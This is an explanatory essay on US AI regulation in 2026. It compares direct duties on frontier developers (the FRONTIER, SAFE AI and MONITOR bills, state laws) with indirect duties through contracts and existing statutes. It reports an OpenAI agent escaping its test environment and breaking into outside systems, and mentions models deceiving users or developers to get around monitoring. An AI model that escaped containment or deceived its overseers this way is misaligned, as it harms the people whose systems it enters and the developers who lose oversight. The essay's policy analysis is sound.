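# Regulating AI through existing federal law or regulating frontier developers directly: the choice in the United States

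## What is the difference between direct and indirect regulation of AI?

Direct regulation of artificial intelligence places legal duties on a company because it develops AI models. Indirect regulation places AI duties on a company because it does something that other law already governs, such as selling to the federal government, filing a tax return or issuing shares. The debate in the United States is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By December 2026 Congress had passed no statute aimed at frontier developers as such. Their federal obligations apply to them as contractors, exporters, employers or sellers to the public.

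### Who handles a model, and at what stage

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. The weights are the finished product. Someone then has to host the model on servers, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Other firms sell products built on the model, such as coding assistants. The last party in the chain is the deployer, a company or agency that uses someone else's model. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains, hosts and sells models. Some developers also publish their weights. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer then has little control over what happens to it.

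A legal duty can apply at any of four stages in a model's life: training, internal deployment, release to customers or the public, and use. During internal deployment, a developer uses its own model inside the company, whether or not it later releases the model.

The stage at which a rule applies matters because an AI model can cause harm before its release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing it. It broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two models behind the agent was an unreleased internal prototype, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered that model.

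Two months later, OpenAI held back at two of the other stages, training and release. It paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because of safety concerns. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count the pause among that month's voluntary measures. At the use stage, duties tend to fall on the deployer. For example, California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September, forbids employers from leaving discipline and firing decisions to AI alone.

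### An example of each

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that circulated in the House of Representatives in June 2026, is an example of direct regulation. According to *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Brooks Pierce, the draft would require "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue, to publish their models' intended uses, their risk assessments and the steps they had taken to reduce the risks. They would also have to report a critical safety incident to federal authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties would apply to a company because it trains frontier models and has enough revenue, regardless of who its customers are.

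Direct regulation can go further than requiring developers to publish and report information. Licensing forbids an activity until a public body has approved the company or the product. Audit rules require outsiders to check a developer's work, and liability lets courts make the developer pay for harm that has already happened.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, created an indirect duty in autumn 2026 when it issued a contract clause on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and generally does not cover contractors that only use AI internally. A developer takes on this duty by accepting a federal contract, so it can decline the contract if it dislikes the terms. A duty placed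 directly on frontier developers would be harder to avoid, because a company would have to stop being a frontier developer to escape it.

The GSA's drafts show that who must comply depends on what a rule attaches duties to. In June, PubKGroup, a news service on government contracting, reported that the proposed clause tied duties to four roles in the supply chain (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider). The final clause attaches duties to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had asked for something like this over the summer, in words that sum up the indirect approach: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Supporters of direct regulation hold the opposite view, that building a sufficiently powerful model is itself the reason for the duty.

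Indirect duties can also apply to the early stages of a model's life, because the hook determines which companies owe a duty but not how far into their work it extends. The GSA clause, for example, obliges a contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" its model to answer factual questions accurately.

### The four parts of a legal duty

Legal scholars have sorted regulation into a great many types. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, cut through them in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation’s Four Core Components* (2012), where he argued that every regulation has a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. A slight variation on his scheme suits the comparison of AI rules. The trigger is the legal test that decides who is covered. The duty is what those companies must do, the sanction is what happens if they fail, and the enforcer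 is whoever can impose it. The two examples come apart like this:

| | House discussion draft | GSA contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing frontier models, with revenue above $500 million | Selling the government a language-model system that handles government data |
| Duty | Publish risk information; report critical incidents | Among others, report a material violation within 72 hours |
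| Sanction | Fines of up to $1 million a day; court orders | Suspension of the model's use; termination of the contract |
| Enforcer | Federal and state attorneys general, who can seek the court orders | The government as customer, through its contracting officers |

The trigger needs the most care, because what a rule measures can differ from the company it binds. In Coglianese's example of air pollution, a rule can cap the emissions of each smokestack or of the whole factory. The factory must comply either way, but a factory-wide cap lets it run one dirty smokestack if the others are clean. AI rules can likewise measure the company, by its revenue, or the model, by the computing power used to train it. A revenue test leaves out a small company with a very capable model. A computing test would catch that company but could miss an equally capable model trained with less computing power.

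Duties differ in how much they leave the company to decide. Coglianese distinguishes commands to take a particular step, reach a particular outcome, disclose information, or draw up one's own plan. The House draft mainly requires disclosure, so a developer would still decide how much risk to accept, and the public would learn what it had decided. Besides imposing penalties, regulators can grant or withhold something a company wants, such as a product approval. Federal contracts work the same way, and the threat of losing one matters most to companies that sell a lot to the government.

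### Statutes, rules, orders and contract clauses

The same duty can appear in four kinds of federal instrument, and the choice of instrument affects how many companies the duty binds and how long it is likely to last.

A statute is the strongest form of regulation and the hardest to get. Congress passes it, the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto), and it binds whomever it names until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

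An agency can make rules only with power that Congress has delegated to it, and a valid rule is as binding as a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal, typically allows at least 30 days for public comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House reviews significant rules before publication. A court can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated the Constitution or skipped a required step.

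Repealing a rule takes an agency nearly as much work as making one. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that the agency must generally go through notice and comment again. It must also give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that weigh against it, and consider people who have come to rely on the old rule. Courts examine the repeal as closely as they would a new rule. Congress can overturn a rule more quickly through a fast-track vote of disapproval under the Congressional Review Act.

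Executive orders are easier to issue and undo than statutes. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, stresses that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A president therefore cannot use one to impose duties on private companies without such authority. A later president can generally revoke an order, and Congress can cancel the effect of any order that rests on delegated power. In his order of 2 June 2026 on AI and national security, President Trump asked developers to give the government voluntary access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a preview of about two weeks while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested them. Lau and colleagues report that a White House official said afterwards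 that "no such permission is required or granted".

A contract clause binds the companies that sign the contract. It can also bind others through flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers, so a developer may be bound by federal terms without having dealt with the government. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contract matters from notice and comment, which lets an agency adopt and change contract terms quickly. The GSA still took two rounds of comments before issuing its clause as a "class deviation" from its purchasing regulation, a form of policy that stands until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

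### The position in December 2026

Congress has argued about frontier AI for most of 2026 without passing a law on it. In mid-September no bill seemed to have enough support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Three proposals put forward by 4 December were more ambitious. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would preempt (override) stronger state laws. States have moved faster than Congress. Illinois enacted an AI safety law in July, and California created frameworks in September for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

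The federal government also has voluntary promises from companies, as well as contract terms. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September and are now due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not a statute or a rule, so breaking its promises would not by itself break the law.

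Trump thinks the government needs no new powers. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted in September. His claim has some support. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department used existing law to place two Anthropic models under export controls, which the administration lifted only after a standoff with the company. But export law covered those models because they might go abroad, and existing law may not give the government as much power over how a company trains a model or uses it internally.

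Direct and indirect regulation are two ends of a range. Between passing an entirely new AI law and relying on old statutes as they stand, Congress can write AI duties into existing statutes. Two bills from July 2026 would both do this, but they differ in whom they regulate. The AI Ads Act would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 to make clear that its ban on fraudulently posing as a campaign covers AI-generated content. Whoever ran the fraud would be breaking election law, and the company that built the model would have no new duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call adds that the Department of Homeland Security would gain the power to order a shutdown. This bill is direct regulation even though it amends an existing law,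 because a company would be covered for developing a powerful system.

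## Why attach AI duties to existing federal law?

Supporters of indirect regulation argue that Congress is more likely to pass it, that existing agencies can enforce it, and that it doesn't require defining a frontier model first. They add that small duties are easier to change than a large new law, and that the law should regulate uses of AI because harm comes from how people use it. These arguments are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

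### Getting a provision through Congress

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026. One of them would have imposed transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements on developers of advanced AI. By 17 September none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). McDaniel wrote in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) that the House then left Washington early and did not plan to return until after the November midterm elections.

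The Senate was no closer to acting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI proposals there, none with a timetable for a vote: Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. AI risk was nonetheless getting attention. That same month, as Lau and colleagues recount, a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic over existential risk went viral, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

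The House did pass one AI-related bill that week, which would make state utility regulators consider a standard under which utilities charge data centres the full cost of the new power they need. This is a very mild form of indirect regulation, since it works through utility law and only requires regulators to consider the standard. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described an electricity-cost measure as "relatively toothless" and as the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

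Congress can also attach a provision to a bill it feels it must pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill it has passed every year for more than six decades. Few members will vote down the whole bill because they dislike one section. In July 2026, senators put three bills on AI chips into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's managers assemble for the Senate to accept together. Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that together the three bills would keep advanced chips from foreign competitors, require security mechanisms that detect smuggling, and stop China from getting chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would extend an existing ban on exporting the most advanced chips to "countries of concern" for 18 months, according to its sponsor,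 Senator Jim Banks (2026).

All three build on export law, so they apply to the sale of chips or equipment abroad. They advanced despite serious opposition. Semafor reported in August that the White House was against them. In November *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, urged Congress to leave such measures out of the defence bill for the sake of the American chip industry. But in early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, from both parties then led more lawmakers to support the package. The defence bill put before the House that month included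 language from all three acts, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

AI proposals had fared worse the year before. The Senate attached the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority access to advanced chips, to its version of the defence bill. Microsoft supported the act and Nvidia opposed it. The House version left it out, and Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that negotiators were likely to drop it from the final text. An attempt to limit state AI laws through the same bill also failed.

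So the defence bill offers a way past the blockage, though an unreliable one. It is also weaker evidence for indirect regulation than it first appears, because the chip provisions are aimed at China and so had backers that AI safety bills lack. Three right-leaning groups that lobbied for them, including Heritage Action, called American dominance in AI chips "a national and economic security imperative". Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the package as "a major step forward in protecting America's competitive edge in AI". Procedurally, Congress could attach a duty on frontier developers to the same bill if it had comparable support.

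The chip provisions also do little about the safety of American models. They restrict what China can buy, but a developer training a model in Texas would have no new duty to test it. This kind of mismatch is a persistent problem with regulating AI through existing law. Lawmakers choose which law to build on partly by what is politically feasible, and that law may have little to do with the risk that worries them.

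Must-pass bills also leave little time for debate. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December and includes a water resources act, a forestry act and the year's intelligence authorisation. The next day, The News International's *US defense bill proposes new AI chip export curbs on China* (2026) reported that the House might vote that week on the 4,000-page bill. The objection is weaker for the chip measures than for most riders. Their supporters had argued for them publicly for months, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. A duty that first appeared in the December text would not have had this scrutiny.

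### Relying on agencies that already exist

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, March 2026) advises against setting up a new federal agency to write rules for AI. It would rely on existing regulators with "subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework is a list of requests to Congress and binds nobody.

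One practical argument for using existing law is that agencies are already equipped to enforce it. A bank regulator, for example, has examiners, powers to demand documents, penalties it can impose and decades of court rulings on what its statutes mean. A new AI agency would have to compete for staff with the companies it regulated, then wait for courts to settle the limits of its powers.

Free-market groups, by contrast, liked the framework because they want less regulation overall. The Pelican Institute's *A Foundation to Build Upon* called it "a welcome respite from the regulatory barrage currently taking place in state legislatures". *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, discussed the recommendation against a new rulemaking body under the heading "Preventing Regulatory Proliferation". The American National Standards Institute, which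 coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, highlighted the framework's support for industry-led standards in *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson went further, saying of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," as Roll Call reported.

Much of the framework would extend or confirm existing law. The White House asks Congress to affirm that child privacy protections apply to AI systems and to strengthen current enforcement against AI-enabled scams. The framework proposes much less for frontier models. The White House wants national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do, and to plan for the security concerns they raise, partly by consulting developers. Developers would not have to submit models for testing.

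The framework would also stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general laws against developers, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. Together, these recommendations would leave no dedicated federal or state regulator for training and internal deployment. The indirect route does not require that outcome, since Congress could rely on existing federal agencies and still let states regulate AI development.

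Direct regulation can also use an existing agency. New York's RAISE Act, which Reason contrasts with the framework, set up an office to regulate large developers, but placed it inside the state's existing Department of Financial Services. The main bills in Congress would also use existing departments. Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI, and the bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety. The argument for using existing agencies helps Congress decide who should enforce a duty, but not whether to place that duty on developers.

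Existing agencies may also lack the necessary expertise in AI. A regulator that knows lending well may be unable to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the most developed criticism of the indirect approach, describes the government's "dearth of technical expertise" on AI. Courts have a similar difficulty. A New York federal court had to apply the old rules on attorney-client privilege to AI without any guidance from Congress. The law firm McGuireWoods cites the case and warns that existing doctrines are being applied to questions "they were never designed to answer".

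Another problem is that nobody would be responsible for the whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a very capable autonomous agent from which the company has withheld dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Each might be acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous. An agency that looks only at the product sold in its own sector could easily miss this. A coordinating office could pool the agencies' information, but only information they have the power to request.

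Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants Congress to build federal "infrastructure" for AI instead, with "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people". Trahan worries about secrecy, so she wants the Commerce Department to do this work in public view and not the national security agencies.

### Avoiding a definition of a frontier model

A law aimed at frontier models has to define which models it covers, and this is hard to do well. One possible test is the amount of computing used in training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether that should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, and whether a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point should count twice. Every answer gives companies a way to stay just under the threshold and gives regulators a reason to investigate how companies calculated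 their totals.

An indirect duty avoids most of these problems. Lawyers and courts already know how to tell whether a company has signed a federal contract or exported a chip, and these tests will still work when training methods change.

Existing law has this advantage mainly over laws that apply only when a model has a certain technical property. Congress could instead decide which developers to regulate using financial figures that accountants can check. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research, and the House discussion draft from June uses revenue.

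Avoiding any definition also has a drawback, because a rule triggered by a federal contract treats a small reseller much like a company training the most capable model in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier firms in America at five to ten, and they want the government to focus its limited attention on those. A trigger that many ordinary businesses also meet would leave less attention for the frontier firms.

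### Keeping room to change course

Nobody knows which AI risks will matter most, and a small duty does less damage if it is a mistake. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's description of AI safety warnings as a "hoax", suggested a similar approach in September. He said industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and then "We could codify some of them."

How easily an indirect duty can be changed depends on the instrument that creates it. The GSA can withdraw its contract clause more easily than Congress can repeal a provision of the defence bill. So the duties that benefit most from a must-pass bill are often harder to revise than those an agency can write alone. An end date helps, as with the 18-month extension in the AI OVERWATCH Act, but direct regulation can have one too. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would override state laws on AI development for only three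 years, and Trahan has said it should "just be the start".

Easy revision also lets a later administration drop a duty that has become more necessary. Lawmakers can revise a rule sensibly only if they are learning something in the meantime. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty is arguably the main job of frontier regulation for now, so they are interested in making developers disclose what they find during training and testing. The government may learn from a purchasing rule how a product performs for its buyer, but it will usually learn much less about models the company has not yet sold. On this point, uncertainty is a reason for a modest direct duty, at least one limited to disclosure.

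### Regulating uses instead of models

The same model can help one person write a job application and another write a fraudulent email. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so the law can punish the second person without regulating the model. The White House framework applies this principle to the states, which should neither unduly burden the use of AI for "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI" nor penalise a developer when someone else breaks the law with its model. Advocates say this approach leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of the argument, since identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already crimes.

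They dispute the claim that regulating uses is the lighter option. Their main example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered seriously until March 2025. Similar bills were proposed in at least a dozen states. The Texas bill would have covered AI systems whose decisions had a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as jobs. Developers, distributors and business users would all have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

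The problem was the bill's definition of "decision", which included the smaller choices that lead up to a final one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. An employer who used a language model to help draft the job description might have needed one too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that such paperwork would deter some companies from using AI and lead others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. Developers would then have fewer customers.

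This is good evidence that use-based rules can be burdensome, but weaker evidence against indirect regulation in general. House Bill 1709 was a sweeping new AI law, not a duty attached to a narrow existing provision. A contract clause that applies only to federal suppliers would not cover an employer's job advertisement. The criticism applies more strongly to a plan to govern all of AI through sector rules, because a general-purpose model is used in nearly every sector and its developer's customers could face different duties in each.

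Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that some of the risks that concern them most arise before anyone uses the model, and this objection is harder to answer. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and its eventual users will have little ability to detect this. The model may even try to defraud or blackmail them. Other dangers don't involve using the model at all, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method that the company had guarded badly, or an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems. The unreleased OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in had no customers whose use a regulator could have examined.

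Some indirect duties, such as those in the GSA clause, extend back into development. Ball and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that rules on use could address some of the risks if a developer used its own model to trade on financial markets. In both cases, another body of law already covers what the company is doing. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research may give existing regulators no similar basis for acting.

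## What would licences, approvals and audits for frontier developers reach?

A law aimed at frontier developers could cover their internal research, but its effect would depend on what it requires. The mildest version makes developers publish a safety plan. Stronger versions add outside audits, then government testing, then a power to block a dangerous model. The strictest requires a licence before release.

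### From safety plans to prior approval

California and New York have enacted the mildest version. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also give the state summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

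Neither state sets a limit on risk, so a company could comply by publishing an undemanding plan and following it. But if it publishes a cautious plan and then ignores it, the state can penalise the company, which nobody could do when such plans were voluntary.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 added audits to this approach. Developers above the same $500 million threshold would face an independent audit every six months, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then reworked the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would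 also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that Commerce licenses.

An auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework, while a verifier would judge whether its precautions are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving dangerous conduct such as a cyberattack. It leaves the verifier to make the difficult comparison between benefits such as faster drug discovery and a small chance of mass deaths.

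Two other bills would have the government do the testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing programme. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues report that these evaluators would test models against government safety standards before both internal and external deployment.

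The FRONTIER Act has no such standards, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary block a release if the model seems unacceptably dangerous, which sounds easier to show than an imminent catastrophic risk.

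Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would place the strictest controls on release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which independent organisations evaluate advanced models and developers need approval before releasing them. If the government has to issue an order to block a model, a slow or understaffed regulator will let some dangerous models through, whereas under licensing it will hold up safe ones while developers wait for approval.

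Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, rather than MONITOR, the strongest bill in some respects, because it would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources that go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research, which a licence required only at release would not do.

The main proposals compare as follows:

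| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Sanction | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Training frontier models, with revenue above $500 million | Publish risk information; audits every six months; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Federal and state attorneys general | Discussion draft, June 2026; led to FRONTIER |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Reports for all; framework and yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier for very large ones | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | US attorney general and states that opt in; Commerce for emergency orders | Referred to two House committees, 23 July |
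| Revised FRONTIER Act | Developing advanced models | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | New Commerce regulator | Trahan's version; Obernolte not formally on it by 4 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Developing frontier models | Meet government standards; accept embedded evaluators; report incidents | Civil penalties; blocked release; liability to third parties | Commerce and CAISI | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
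| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Obtain approval first | No release without approval | New Commerce regulator | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developing a system trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Submit to Energy Department evaluation | At least $1 million a day | Energy Department | No vote scheduled in September |

The July bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but it made little progress. On 1 September Trahan was still urging the Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote later that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Schiff's bill is the newest, and Targeted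 News Service carried his announcement on 3 December.

### Deciding who counts as a frontier developer

The 10²⁶ figure goes back to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It was a reasonable proxy for capability at the time, because developers mostly made models more capable by training them with more computing power. A company also knows roughly how much computing power it has used before anyone can test the finished model.

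The amount of computing behind a model became a worse guide to what it could do when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. This was a small, cheap model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved about 70% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics competition, far more than GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. It also did better than o1-preview, a larger reasoning model released the same day.

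A computing threshold can become too high or too low over time. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, or let a model use more computation when it answers, and neither technique adds much to the operations counted in that model's training. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so ordinary companies eventually cross a threshold that only a few could once reach.

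The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this. Its total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run. Commerce would also have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them. It could therefore exclude harmless models, but could not lower a threshold to cover a dangerous model that falls below it. The bill imposes this limit although it also requires officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold.

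Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based trigger, which depends on a company's total spending on AI research, would let the regulator examine everything the company does that creates risk, including its small models. But a company that found a very cheap way to build a dangerous model could stay below the spending threshold.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It measures large developers by their revenue and AI spending, however they account for that spending. But a company must first have trained a model above the computing threshold, and its safety framework needs to cover only its "frontier models". A present-day equivalent of o1-mini from a company the bill covers could therefore fall outside the framework even if it were dangerous.

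The June draft of the Great American AI Act set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act, in July, lowered it to $50 million over the previous 36 months but also required at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI would meet only the July test. An established software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $200 million on a single frontier model would meet only the June test. The July test fits the purpose better, because AI spending is a better indicator of what a company might build than revenue is.

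The bill still leaves a gap. A laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would fail the revenue test however much it spent, so it would not need a safety framework or an audit. It also would not have to publish a report until it gave outsiders access to the model, because the bill's definition of "deploy" doesn't include internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and Commerce could still issue an emergency order. But the gap matters because indirect rules are hard to apply to a company that uses its best model only internally. Congress could close most of the gap by covering companies that meet either the revenue or the spending test, instead of requiring both.

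The fines would also be a smaller burden for larger companies. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. Because the fine is charged daily, 30 days of one violation would bring the totals to 6% and 0.06%. Even the fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would be only about 7% of the larger company's daily revenue, although wilful defiance would also be a crime. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

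### Training and internal deployment

The July FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to cover decisions about using a model internally as well as about releasing it, whatever the developer sells. The developer would also have to report catastrophic risks that arise from internal use. Critical safety incidents would include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception would count only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

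OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours as a loss of control, even though one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft allowed 15 days.

But reporting an escape doesn't prevent one. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking in August to add language on containing models. The bill's emergency power might not have applied. The Secretary would have needed to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company could easily fall short of that. *Congress moves at tech pace* likewise criticizes the bill as a whole for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.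 The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal deployment would address this case better, provided the tests work.

A regulator would also need a way to make its orders effective. The shutdown requirement in the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced in July, would help. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could no longer use older statutes for that purpose. Trahan sees improvising with older statutes as part of the problem, and has called existing federal AI governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

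### Where the direct route falls short

American law has limited power over a developer abroad. The FRONTIER Act's definition could cover a foreign company that does business in the United States, but Commerce would find it hard to inspect a training run in another country or collect a fine from a company with no American assets. A rule can make an American developer assess an open-weight model before publishing its weights, but an order to suspend the model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a foreign developer publishes the weights, the model may be in use before an American licensing law applies to it.

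Supporters can fairly reply that a law can be useful without covering every developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten frontier firms in America, and a regulator could learn a lot by supervising those well. This argument weakens as foreign and open-weight models catch up, because Americans would then face the same risks from models that no federal official had examined.

CAISI's capacity is a more immediate constraint. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference. A developer just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on average at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, about 33 times as much. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House Science panel in June approved Obernolte's separate bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Congress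 must still appropriate any money it authorises. The SAFE AI Act would rely most heavily on CAISI, which would judge how fast models should be allowed to improve.

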